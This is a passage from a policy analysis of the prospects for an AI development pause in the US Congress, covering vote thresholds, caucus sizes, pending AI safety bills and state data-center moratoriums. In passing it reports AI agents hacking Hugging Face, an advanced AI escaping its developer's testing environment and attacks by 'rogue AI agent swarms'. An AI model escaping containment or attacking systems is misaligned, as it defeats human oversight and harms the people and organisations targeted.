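| Hurdle | Votes needed | If every Democrat votes yes | Pivotal legislator |
|---|---|---|---|
| House majority | 218 | 42 votes to spare | 43rd least supportive Democrat |
| Senate majority | 51 | 5 votes to spare | 6th least supportive Democrat |
| Ending Senate debate | 60 | 4 Republicans needed | 4th most supportive Republican |
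| House veto override | 290 | 30 Republicans needed | 30th most supportive Republican |
| Senate veto override | 67 | 11 Republicans needed | 11th most supportive Republican |

For each Louisiana seat that Democrats won, an override would need one fewer House Republican. In the Senate, an override takes two-thirds of those voting, so 60 votes would be enough if ten senators were absent. But ending debate takes 60 votes however many senators are present, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against.

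An audit bill and a pause need the same number of votes, but a pause needs the pivotal Republican to be further along the line. The fourth most supportive Republican senator must be above 1.5 for an audit bill at 3 and above 4 for a pause at 8. Josh Hawley's testing bill makes four Republican votes for mandatory testing conceivable, but no Republican senator has publicly backed a general halt.

The Democratic landslide also removed some of the Republicans who were most open to restrictions. Adam Hamilton, a Democrat, won the Kansas Senate seat of Roger Marshall, who supported local data-center moratoriums. Cait Conley won the New York district of Mike Lawler, a coauthor of the Stop Rogue AI Act. The New Democrat Coalition's *New Dems Welcome 40 New Members, Coalition Grows to Record 142 Members* (2026) lists her among the new members. Democrats usually gain seats where Republicans have the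 most reason to compromise. They therefore need fewer Republican votes than before, but must find them among members from safer seats.

### The 60-vote rule and the veto

The 60-vote rule still stood in early December. In November 2025, Trump urged Senate Republicans to abolish it so they could pass his program, but Majority Leader John Thune and many of his colleagues resisted, according to The Independent's *Trump admits Republicans ‘likely’ to lose midterms unless they end Senate filibuster* (2025). Now Indivisible, a progressive organization, wants Democrats to abolish the rule on the first day of the new session, and some current and incoming lawmakers are open to the idea, Anews' *As US Democrats look to next era* (2026) reports. Chuck Schumer has indicated that Senate Democrats will soon debate changes, according to Shutt and Figueroa's *Schumer Defeats Van Hollen In Closed-Door Vote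 For US Senate Majority Leader*. A simple majority can change how the rule works, so Democrats could do so without Republicans if no more than five of their own senators refused.

Ending the filibuster would do little for a pause while Trump is president. A bill could pass the Senate with 51 votes, but overriding his veto would still take 67. The change would help a bill that he would sign but that fewer than 60 senators supported, or any bill that a more sympathetic president might sign after January 2029. It would also let Democrats force him to veto a pause publicly. GZERO Media's *Hard Number* reports that Democrats expect vetoes of popular bills on other subjects, such as Medicaid, to hurt him.

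Trump may treat the veto as a bargaining tool. Shutt and Figueroa quote him predicting in November that he would veto several bills and then start offering to sign bills in exchange for changes. James Talarico, the Democrat who won a Senate seat in Texas, wants his party to accept such deals and make the rest of Trump's presidency productive, according to The Korea Times' *After midterm sweep, Democrats split over Trump, cost-cutting agenda*. On AI, the obvious deal would exchange a federal safety standard for preemption of state laws, which Republican leaders in Congress want. A similar deal for a halt to development is much harder to imagine.

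### If moderates vote no

Many Democrats favor milder measures and would probably vote against a pause. The sizes of the party's House caucuses give a rough idea of how many could defect.

The New Democrat Coalition, the main centrist caucus, includes 55% of House Democrats. It announced 142 members on November 11, and JNS's *House Democrats' Israel focus to center on peace, two-state solution* later gave the total as 143, including 41 first-term members. The smaller, more conservative Blue Dog Coalition has an estimated 23 members, according to Popli's *A Guide to the 4 Caucuses That Could Shape the Democratic House*.

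The size of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, which Casar chairs, is less certain. The New Republic's *So Who's Running the Party Now* reported that it had 101 members at the time of the election, and Rahmanan's *The 100-day blue honeymoon before the messy Democratic divorce* (2026) reported that it expected at least 25 more. But Popli's late-November estimate was only "105+" House members, perhaps because some members are leaving Congress and some newcomers hadn't joined yet. The table uses 105 as a minimum.

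| Democrats voting no | Democrats voting yes | Republicans needed for a majority | Republicans needed for an override |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 260 | 0 | 30 |
| All 23 Blue Dogs | 237 | 0 | 53 |
| Half of the New Democrats (72) | 188 | 30 | 102 |
| All 143 New Democrats | 117 | 101 | 173 |
| Everyone outside the Progressive Caucus | 105 | 113 | 185 |

A pause could pass the House without any Blue Dog or Republican votes. It would fail if every Republican and 43 Democrats voted no, and 43 is only 30% of the New Democrats. If members' views on AI follow their general ideology, the pivotal House member for a simple majority is therefore probably a New Democrat. In the last case in the table, an override would be impossible because Republicans will have at most 175 seats.

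Members can belong to more than one caucus, so adding the caucus totals together would count some of them more than once. Nine of the 14 new Blue Dogs whom Popli names are also on the New Democrats' list of newcomers. Two others, Sam Forstag of Montana and Bob Brooks of Pennsylvania, have also joined the Progressive Caucus.

Caucus membership is also an imperfect guide to views on AI. Manny Rutinel, who wrote a state AI law in Colorado, has joined the New Democrats. The Progressive Caucus includes many members who don't usually fight their leaders, according to Solender's *House Democrats face epic power struggle over their massive majority* (2026). Democratic strategist Oliver Libby told The New Republic that neither wing of the party has a single ideology. The number of defections could therefore be well above or below the table's figures.

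Neither large caucus has put a pause near the top of its agenda. Popli describes a New Democrat program on household expenses and a ten-part progressive one on affordability. The only AI proposal he mentions is the progressives' plan to ban surveillance pricing. Democrats also plan votes on Medicaid and health insurance tax credits in their first 100 days, according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). A pause bill would have to compete with these for floor time.

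Medicare for All, a plan for universal public health insurance, is a useful comparison because progressives have campaigned for it for years. Representative Jared Huffman, one of its cosponsors, told Solender that it was "not going to happen in the next two years and everybody knows that". If he is sure it will fail under a 260-seat majority, a pause presumably has worse odds, because it has a shorter history and fewer declared supporters.

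In the Senate, a pause would need one more Republican vote for each Democrat who votes no. Jimison and Diaz name four incoming Democrats from solidly conservative states: Hamilton of Kansas, Josh Turek of Iowa, Annie Andrews of South Carolina and Talarico of Texas. If all four voted no, a pause would need eight Republicans to end debate and 15 to override a veto. This example is based only on the states they represent, not on anything they have said about a pause.

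### Why supporters of a ban might reject a mild bill

So far, the model assumes that anyone who likes a strict bill will also vote for a mild one. If the status quo, q, is at 0 and the bill is at 3, a member at 10 should vote yes, because the bill is 7 units away and the status quo is 10. But legislators on the far left and far right sometimes vote together against the center. Rahmanan recalls that in March 2011, 54 House Republicans voted against a short-term funding bill even though it cut $6 billion. The party's conservatives wanted deeper cuts, while many Democrats opposed the bill because it cut too much.

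The political scientists JBrandon Duck-Mayr and Jacob Montgomery study this pattern in *Ends Against the Middle* (2023). Most methods for estimating legislators' positions from their votes assume that support for a bill only rises or only falls from left to right. If a left-wing Democrat votes with Republicans against a Democratic bill, these methods treat the vote as a sign of moderation. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery's method allows support to rise and then fall, so legislators at both ends can oppose the same bill. They applied it to votes in the Congress of 2019–2020, among other data, and found it fit better than standard methods.

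A member might reject a mild bill to hold out for a stronger one. Suppose a member at 10 believes that defeating a bill at 3 creates a probability p of passing a bill at 8 later, while accepting the mild bill ends that chance. Accepting leaves the member 7 units from the policy they want. Rejecting leaves them an average of 10(1 − p) + 2p = 10 − 8p units away, so they should hold out only if p is greater than 37.5%. A member at 5 should never hold out, because the mild bill is 2 units away and the strict one would be 3.

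If a mild law doesn't reduce the chance of a strict one, however, accepting it leaves the member at 10 an average of 7 − 5p units away. That is closer than the 10 − 8p from rejecting it, unless the strict bill is certain to pass. Supporters of a ban therefore disagree largely about whether a mild law would use up Congress's willingness to act or make further steps easier.

With Trump in office, the chance of a bill at 8 becoming law before 2029 is probably far below 37.5%. Supporters could wait for a different president, but those who expect superintelligence soon may not think they have time. Some may still vote no, because a member can win approval from activists by rejecting a weak bill, especially if their vote won't change the outcome.

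Holdouts matter more in the Senate than in the House. Before the election, a group of incoming House progressives known as the "Bloc" planned to demand concessions in exchange for their votes. Solender reports that the plan failed because the Democratic majority is so large that leaders can lose dozens of votes. In the Senate, a mild bill that lost Sanders and Abdul El-Sayed would need six Republicans instead of four to end debate.

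The best test for an ends-against-the-middle split would be a final vote on an audit bill such as the Frontier Act. In such a split, backers of the Sanders–Casar ban and strongly deregulatory Republicans would vote no, while New Democrats and Republicans like Jay Obernolte would vote yes. Researchers would also want a vote on an amendment adding a pause, to show that the left thought the bill too weak. Members who supported that amendment and then opposed the final bill would fit the theory well.

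A progressive might oppose an audit bill because it preempts state laws, even if they considered its audits strict enough. A separate vote on removing preemption would help distinguish that objection from the view that the audits are too weak. A vote on the annual defense bill would reveal much less about members' views on AI, because they would have many other reasons to support or oppose it.

No recorded vote in Congress appears to show this pattern on AI yet. The best-known AI vote, the Senate's 99–1 vote in July 2025 against the moratorium on state AI laws, was too lopsided to show a split between the center and the extremes.

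### When the status quo becomes less attractive

An AI accident could win votes for a bill without changing its text. Let c be the political cost of leaving the law as it is, measured in the same units as distance on the line. A member whose position lies between the status quo and the bill now votes yes when

x > (q + b − c) / 2

If q is 0 and an accident makes c equal to 2, the position above which members vote for the pause, the bill at 8, falls from 4 to 3. For the mild bill at 3, it falls from 1.5 to 0.5. If c rose to just above 3, every member would vote for the mild bill, including those who wanted no restrictions, but only members above about 2.5 would vote for the pause. A serious accident is therefore likely to make support for a mild law nearly unanimous before it produces enough votes for a pause.

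An accident could also change what members want, moving x itself. A member who had doubted that a company could lose control of its AI might decide that audits would not be enough. Much would depend on how members interpreted the event. Lau and colleagues report that a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by George Whitesides, Don Beyer and Nathaniel Moran, plans to assess the causes of AI failures quickly and advise Congress on its response. The caucus has more than two dozen House members from both parties. If they blamed a faulty safeguard at one company, Congress might tighten audits, but evidence that no developer could control its models would strengthen the case for a pause. An accident involving a Chinese system could instead persuade some members that the United States had to move faster.

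Trump would be the most valuable convert. If an accident persuaded him to sign a pause, the number of Republican votes needed would fall from 11 to four in the Senate and from 30 to none in the House, assuming all Democrats voted yes. He could probably also persuade some Republicans to vote for it.

A patchwork of state laws works differently because it adds restrictions as well as costs. Democrats will hold 30 governorships after flipping six, and Lau and colleagues expect that states may move faster than Congress. Suppose state laws together amount to a restriction of 2, and the industry's allies see complying with many different rules as an extra cost of 1.5. Even an ally at 0 would then prefer a federal bill at 3 that replaced those laws, because the bill is 3 units away and the status quo is effectively 3.5. A Democrat at 5 who saw no cost in the patchwork would also support the bill,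 because it is stricter than the state laws.

That Democrat would not vote for a weaker federal law. If Congress proposed to replace the state laws with a bill at 1, the Democrat at 5 would be 4 units from the bill and 3 from the status quo.

The same patchwork of state laws does not help a pause pass. With q at 2 and c at 1.5, a bill at 8 wins only members above 4.25, a slightly higher cutoff than when there were no state laws. Members who want some restriction already have it, so a strict federal bill offers them a smaller improvement. State laws may therefore help Congress agree on a national safety standard while making a pause harder to pass.

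Lori Trahan's latest plans for the Frontier Act would give up part of this advantage. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she is rewriting the bill to override only state laws less strict than the federal standard, and to require audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte, her Republican coauthor, had not agreed to the changes, and she may go ahead without him. The new version should attract Democrats who objected to losing state protections, and it could pass the House on Democratic votes alone. But companies would still face the strictest state rules, so the industry's allies would have less reason to support the bill, and the Senate would need at least four Republicans to end debate.

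## What Congress has done with pause bills and milder ones

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no pause on AI development and no law requiring companies to test or audit frontier models. Most of the bills that would do either were still in committee. The best-known congressional vote on AI, in July 2025, decided whether states could keep enforcing their own AI laws.

### The 99–1 vote on state AI laws

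Representative Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, first proposed the moratorium on state AI laws. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, writes that Guthrie quickly won over party leaders in both chambers and the White House. Republicans put a ten-year moratorium in their 2025 reconciliation bill.

To satisfy the budget rules, the Senate version tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. States that regulated AI would have lost access to a new $500 million fund, according to Insurance Journal (2025). But Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, said the language held a $42 billion broadband program hostage, according to the committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. The link to broadband also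 lost the moratorium Republican votes. Axios (2025) reported that these Republicans valued their states' existing AI laws and disliked the threat to popular internet grants.

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. It would have lasted five years and spared general laws on matters such as child safety and the use of a person's voice or likeness, as long as they put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. A group of 130 organizations warned that this phrase could still doom state laws protecting children. Cruz wouldn't remove it, and Blackburn abandoned the deal.

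According to the Congressional Record (2025), Cruz then told the Senate that the compromise "would have passed easily" a few hours earlier. He withdrew it, said many colleagues would prefer not to vote, and suggested adopting Blackburn's amendment to strike the whole section by voice vote, which leaves no record of individual positions. Blackburn asked for a roll call anyway. The Senate adopted her amendment 99–1 at 4:24 a.m. on July 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting no, according to the Senate Daily Press Gallery (2025). MeriTalk reports that Cruz voted to strike the provision he had championed.

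The count therefore exaggerates how strongly senators opposed the moratorium. Cruz had a motive to claim that he'd had the votes. But if even a bare majority would have accepted a five-year moratorium, dozens of the 99 would have voted for one that same night. The Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2025) lists 43 recorded votes in that sitting, and many of them closely followed party lines, but Republicans had nothing to gain by defending the AI provision after its own sponsor had given up on it.

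The coalition against the moratorium was broad because its members didn't have to agree on what AI rules should look like. According to PBS News, Arkansas Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders led a majority of Republican governors in opposing it, and parents whose children had died after online harms opposed it too. Cantwell also counted among the opponents 40 state attorneys general and organizations from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress. Microsoft, Meta and the White House technology advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks supported the moratorium, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

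Neither of the amendment's two main sponsors based her case on the risks of frontier AI. Blackburn told the Senate that "this body has proven that they cannot legislate on emerging technology" and praised the states for protecting children and performers. Cantwell mentioned robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving vehicles, and hoped for a national framework that "accelerates U.S. leadership" in AI. Blackburn didn't object to preemption in principle, but she wanted Congress to pass federal laws on privacy and children's online safety before it blocked state ones.

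Some of the Republicans most interested in federal AI rules had liked the moratorium. Jay Obernolte, who later wrote the FRONTIER Act, thought it would give Congress time to decide what to do. Senator Todd Young of Indiana called it a "hand-forcing mechanism" because Congress would have to act once states couldn't, though he apparently wanted it to end with Trump's term. A senator's view of the moratorium was therefore not a reliable sign of how much regulation that senator wanted.

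The vote to strike the moratorium is an even poorer guide to support for a pause. It left the law as it was and put no new restriction on any AI company. A national pause would impose one policy on every state, so the states' rights argument that won over many Republicans could count against it. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says it is easy to agree on "what we don't want" and harder to agree on what to do.

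### The data-center moratorium

On March 25, 2026, Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the first of the two main bills to slow AI. Sanders's office called it "a reasonable pause to the development of AI", although it would halt only data center construction. In PBS News' *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), the Associated Press predicted that the bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber.

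Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version three months later, on June 24, according to the Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). It had nine cosponsors, all Democrats, as Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) reports. The official text of the bill, H.R. 9442, lists Terri Sewell of Alabama and Steve Cohen of Tennessee among them, but not Greg Casar, who would lead the superintelligence ban in the House that September. His Progressive Caucus had about 100 members, so most progressives hadn't joined the bill when it was introduced. The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Foreign Affairs Committee, the second presumably because of the bill's restrictions on exporting AI hardware.

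The moratorium would continue until Congress passed safety legislation that "expressly terminates" it, according to the text quoted in Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. This clause could matter more than the halt itself. Opponents of federal AI rules now get what they want if Congress does nothing. Under the moratorium, companies would need a new law before they could resume building AI data centers, which would give them a strong reason to help pass safety legislation.

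The data-center bill would push the industry to seek a federal law, much as Young had hoped the moratorium on state laws would push supporters of regulation to seek one. But the same design gives moderates a reason to vote no, because 41 senators who liked the halt could keep it in place for years by refusing to end debate on any bill to lift it.

### The reception of the superintelligence ban

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act received far more publicity than support in Congress. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, said a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future". The Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times gave the bill "long odds" because lawmakers had struggled to agree even on less sweeping rules. Sanders and Casar seemed to accept that the sitting Congress wouldn't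 pass it. Common Dreams reports that they asked Democrats to make it a top priority if the party won the midterms.

The Sanders–Casar bill helped shape other proposals from the left. Ro Khanna, who had avoided a direct answer about Sanders's plan in early September, cosponsored the bill, according to Crowell & Moring. He also planned his own bill, the Human Control Over AI Act, which would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards were in place. Because this conditional pause targets one ability, it might attract members who think the Sanders–Casar bill covers too much. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed's framework would ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, create an independent safety agency, and require companies to report breaches.

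Crowell & Moring's analysis lists bans on superintelligence among the ideas with emerging bipartisan support. But the politicians it names as supporting a ban are Sanders, Casar, Khanna and El-Sayed, who all are Democrats or caucus with them. The evidence of bipartisan support is much better for the other idea it mentions, a mandatory kill switch.

### How the milder bills compare

Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23, 2026. *US HB9925* (2026), from the legislation tracker LegiScan, and *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, both give this date. Some accounts, including Crowell & Moring's, give June, when the two released a draft.

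The bill began with three sponsors from each party and had 11 cosponsors by mid-November. Its Republican sponsors gave different reasons for backing it. Scott Franklin of Florida liked that it would cover only a handful of companies and spare startups. Erin Houchin of Indiana pointed out that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. Obernolte and Trahan promised that the bill wouldn't hold back innovation, which sponsors of a pause can't promise.

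One of the Democratic sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, called the situation "a four-alarm fire". He said the bill was "not perfect", but he supported it because he wanted a bill that could pass that Congress and become law.

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day. It would require companies to keep a way of shutting their systems down and let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents. A Senate bill from John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would instead leave control of the switch to the companies.

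A bill that Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar introduced in November 2023 got further than any of these. It cleared committee but expired when the last Congress ended. In September 2026 they were working on a successor with Cruz. Its text wasn't public, but WLRN cites a Politico report that drafts would make companies legally responsible for mitigating the harms their models cause.

The table lists the bills roughly from mildest to strictest. The data-center moratorium is hard to place because it doesn't regulate models.

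| Bill | What it would require | Known support by party | Furthest stage reached | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thune–Klobuchar bill (S. 3312, 2023) | Accountability rules for developers | Led by one Republican and one Democrat | Approved by a Senate committee, then expired | Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026); WLRN |
| Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill (S. 2938) | Mandatory testing before deployment | Led by one Republican and one Democrat | Introduced; sponsors demanded a vote | Solender |
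| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Independent audits and an emergency suspension power | 3 Republicans and 3 Democrats at introduction; 11 cosponsors by November | Referred to two House committees | Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte; LegiScan; Crowell & Moring |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A means of shutdown, which the government could order companies to use | Led by one Republican and one Democrat | Introduced | WLRN; Crowell & Moring |
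| Data-center moratorium (S. 4214, H.R. 9442) | A halt to construction until Congress passes a safety law | House: 10 Democrats and no Republicans at introduction | Referred to two House committees | Broadband Breakfast |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538) | A pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | Sanders and House Democrats; no known Republican | Referred to one committee in each chamber | Crowell & Moring |

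None of the bills introduced in the current Congress appears to have left committee. The milder bills have Republican sponsors, unlike the two that would impose a halt, but bipartisan sponsorship wasn't enough to persuade chairs and leaders to hold a vote.

Congress appears never to have held a recorded vote on a bill or amendment to pause AI development. News coverage of AI legislation through early December mentions no such vote, though it could have missed a failed amendment to a large budget or defense bill. A search of congressional records may also turn up the Blackburn–Cruz compromise, but its "Temporary Pause" heading refers to a halt in enforcing state AI laws.

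### September 2026

In mid-September, Congress was under intense pressure to pass federal AI rules. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face in July, and ten House members had asked their leaders to speed up oversight bills. A researcher had resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could "kill us all in a decade". The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had agreed with Dario Amodei's call for slower development.

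On September 15, Axios published a letter in which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal urged congressional leaders to hold a vote on their testing bill. They wrote that attacks by "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any lingering doubts about the danger, and that industry-led evaluations were not enough. But the House had only that week left before recessing until after the election.

House Speaker Mike Johnson, who controlled the House floor, had already said on television that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation and should "not smother American innovation". On September 15 he said that warnings about AI wiping out humanity were overstated and that companies could "self-police". He added that he and Trump would summon the industry's leaders to the White House. Two weeks later, the companies' chief executives signed the voluntary accord with Trump, which probably helped Republicans argue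 that they had responded.

The Senate's leaders were less dismissive but didn't offer a vote either. Thune, the majority leader, said he was still working with Klobuchar on the "right approach" but wasn't sure it would get "any traction". His deputy, John Barrasso of Wyoming, saw no solution far enough along to get a vote, and cited the short calendar and other priorities. Several Republican senators told Roll Call that AI regulation barely came up at their policy lunch that day.

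Cruz, whose committee would handle much of the legislation, said it was "working hard" toward a possible session to amend and approve an AI bill. He said everything depended on bipartisan agreement. But Cantwell, his Democratic counterpart on the committee, wasn't part of the negotiations. She wanted independent testing and strong federal standards, and she opposed overriding state laws with weak federal ones. Agreement between Cruz and Klobuchar might have been enough to get a bill out of committee, but 60 votes on the floor would have been harder to find without Cantwell.

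Trump made it riskier for Republican leaders to act. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and that the government already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over the companies. Even Tillis, the one senator who had voted to keep the moratorium on state laws, rejected Trump's claim that the danger was a hoax. But he wanted the industry to decide how to regulate itself first. Congress could then put some of the industry's rules into law.

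Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, report that Senator Kennedy planned to seek unanimous consent for his kill-switch bill on September 16. This procedure lets the Senate pass a bill in minutes, but a single objection stops it, and Kennedy didn't know whether anyone would object. He thought passing a broader AI bill would be "impossible" before the election, and probably also in the lame-duck session afterward. In early December, a kill-switch requirement was still only a proposal.

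Leaders may have blocked bills that most members would have supported, or no bill may have had a majority. Roll Call found that none had a critical mass of support. Jeffries pointed to Trahan's work as an example of what his party was doing, even though preemption still divided Democrats. But members rarely unite behind a bill before leaders schedule it, so leaders' decisions partly explain the lack of visible support.

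Members had few ways to force a vote. House rules allow a discharge petition only after a committee has held a bill for 30 legislative days. The FRONTIER and Kill Switch acts, introduced shortly before the August recess, had probably not been in committee that long.

Axios' Solender points out that Congress is most likely to cooperate across party lines during crises. Its major bipartisan laws of 2021 and 2022, including the first big gun safety law in decades, followed the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. But the president supported those laws. In September 2026, the president denied that there was a crisis, and the members who disagreed with him had only a few days to act.

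The episode tested only milder bills, because Sanders and Casar hadn't yet introduced their pause legislation. It suggests that alarm among experts, and even requests from the companies, can't overcome opposition from the president and the Speaker when Congress has little time. A pause would have faced the same obstacles with fewer supporters. How members would act under leaders who wanted a vote is still unknown.

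### Since the election

From January, Democrats will decide which AI bills reach the floor. Jeffries is set to become Speaker, and Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader on December 1. Cantwell is in line to replace Cruz as chair of the Commerce Committee, which received the Senate version of the superintelligence ban. Her framework would require companies to promptly report incidents, including unsafe recursive self-improvement and any loss of control over AI agents. As chair, she could quickly hold hearings on audits and reporting, but nothing in her framework suggests that she would do the same for a pause.

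Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act shows how the new majority has changed the negotiations. When Republicans ran the House, she needed Obernolte and accepted his three-year override of state laws. Now she may go ahead without him. Her new version would leave stricter state laws in force and expand the reporting of safety incidents, according to the Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. The bill needs reintroducing in January anyway, so she can change its text and sponsors then.

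Moran, by contrast, is working more closely with Democrats. He leads the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with two of them, and its members plan to help write AI bills as well as investigate accidents. The caucus can't hold a vote on legislation or force a committee to consider it, but it can give Republicans interested in safety a place to work on proposals without joining a campaign led by Sanders. The founders say they want to reduce AI's dangers without giving up American leadership in the field, so members are more likely to vote for audits than for a halt.

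Democrats also disagree about which committee should be in charge of AI. Lieu had proposed a select committee, a temporary panel of members with different specialties, and in October Jeffries declined to rule one out. But Semafor reported in November that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against the idea to protect their own authority, Lau and colleagues write. Chris Van Hollen, who challenged Schumer for the Senate leadership and lost, had backed a joint committee of both chambers. Schumer has not taken a position.

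The bills now go to several different committees. Energy and Commerce shares the FRONTIER Act with the Science Committee and the data-center moratorium with Foreign Affairs, while the superintelligence ban went to Oversight. A single panel could compare the proposals and perhaps combine them, but its usefulness would depend on its powers. The House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party can investigate and make recommendations, but it can't send bills to the floor. A similar AI committee could hold hearings on a pause and draw attention to it, but the existing committees would still decide whether it got a vote.

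None of the AI-related measures that advanced during the lame-duck session would restrain what American companies develop. On November 9, the Senate voted 73–25 to advance the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, according to Crowell & Moring. Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican, and others wrote it to change federal permitting and to protect electricity customers from the costs of data centers. A bill addressing one common complaint about data centers can thus easily clear 60 votes, although many senators may have cared more about permits.

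Johnson and Jeffries both supported using the annual defense bill to limit chip exports. Lawmakers had pushed harder for those limits after a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. Johnson thus backed restricting Chinese access to computing power weeks after refusing to restrict American developers. Supporters of a pause could see export limits as a first step, because the limits would make it harder for China to overtake companies that had paused. Opponents could reply that the limits protect an American lead that a pause would waste.

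On December 4, AP found no clear consensus on what a final AI bill should contain. The leading proposals were federal safety standards, independent evaluation, incident reporting and transparency, and Congress still hadn't decided whether to override state laws. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested that Democrats look for common ground with the framework Trump sent Congress in March, but he doubted they could do so and still satisfy their voters. Nat Purser, whose research institute supports mandatory audits, was more hopeful and saw "real dealmaking potential in the next Congress". She argued that public interest in AI and a growing number of state laws were pressuring Congress to act.

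## Moratoriums in states and localities

Unlike Congress, states and towns have voted on moratoriums. In 2026, New York halted the construction of new large data centers, Maine came close to doing the same, and voters in dozens of communities backed local limits. All of these measures restrict data centers rather than AI models, so they are only indirect evidence about the political feasibility of an AI pause.

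### Statewide moratoriums

Maine's legislature acted first. Its bill, L.D. 307, would have stopped state and local governments from approving data centers of 20 megawatts or more for about 18 months, until November 2027, while a state council studied the centers' effects on electricity customers, the power grid and the environment. Democratic Representative Melanie Sachs sponsored the bill, which passed with bipartisan support, according to NEPM's *'Incredibly disappointed'* (2026). "Bipartisan" could mean a few Republican votes or a large share of the party, and Democrats could have passed the bill alone because they controlled both chambers.

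Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat who was then running for the US Senate, vetoed the bill on April 24. She supported a moratorium in principle but wanted to exempt a $550 million data center planned for the town of Jay, on the site of a paper mill that closed in 2023. Lawmakers had voted down that exemption. Mills wrote that the project would bring more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones, and that she "would have signed this bill" if it had exempted the project (Mishler, *Gov. Mills Vetoes Maine Data Center Ban*, 2026).

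Emails later showed that the developer had solicited local letters of support to give Mills "cover" for the veto (O'Connor, 2026, *Jay data center developer sought to give Janet Mills ‘cover’*). The support may still have been genuine, since Jay's elected Select Board had voted to approve the project.

The Maine House then voted 72–65 in favor of overriding the veto, short of the 101 votes needed, according to Common Dreams' *Maine Lawmakers Fail to Override Mills' Data Center Ban Veto*. The majority also fell short of 92 votes, which would have been two-thirds of the members who voted. If Mills meant what she wrote, adding a single exemption to the bill would have made Maine the first state to adopt a moratorium.

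New York's legislature passed its own bill in June, on the last official day of its session (Hallum, 2026, *New York State Lawmakers Pass One-Year Data Center Construction Moratorium*). Democrats control both chambers there too. The bill would halt permits for new data centers of 20 megawatts or more for one year, exempting only public research. It would also impose permanent rules, including special electricity and water rates, payments to communities, and 90% renewable energy by 2040, according to BTPM's *Push still on for more extensive data center legislation* (2026). The industry may dislike these rules more than the halt, because they would outlast it.

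New York Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, said in May that she was "not talking about a flat-out moratorium" on data centers, but she ordered one in July. WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026) reports that the moratorium lasts up to a year and covers data centers that can use at least 50 megawatts, enough to power more than 45,000 homes. During that time, the state will study how data centers affect energy, water and noise. Hochul's order has more exemptions than the legislature's bill. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, prefers the order to the bill.

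Hochul put the order at the center of her reelection campaign. Her Republican challenger, Bruce Blakeman, opposed it and accused her of creating "a hostile atmosphere to businesses". Voters supported the moratorium two to one in an August poll by Siena University, but only 2% of likely voters told Quinnipiac in October that AI data centers were the most important issue in their vote. As of late November, she hadn't signed or vetoed the legislature's stricter bill, and she has until the end of the year to decide (WAMC's *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself*, 2026).

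The main Republican example is Greg Abbott's pause in Texas. It halts new data-center connections to the power grid during an energy audit, according to *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, an analysis by Slade, Stockton and colleagues for the progressive outlet More Perfect Union. Data centers already use 8% of the state's power.

A halt to connections is narrower than a halt to construction, since a developer that generates its own electricity may not need a connection. It also leaves existing data centers running. Abbott acted on his own authority, so Republican legislators did not have to vote. His pause shows that a Republican governor who had courted the industry would interrupt its growth when the grid was under strain and he faced reelection, but it isn't evidence that he wanted to slow AI.

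At least 15 more states were considering a ban or moratorium in October, according to a count by the National Conference of State Legislatures reported by WXXI News. In Ohio, campaigners proposed a constitutional amendment to ban data centers above 25 megawatts but failed to collect the 413,487 signatures they needed by July 1. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) reports that they now aim for November 2027. Ohio's governor-elect, Democrat Amy Acton, supported a statewide moratorium in her campaign, as did Gina Hinojosa in Texas.

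| Measure | Data centers covered | Length | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
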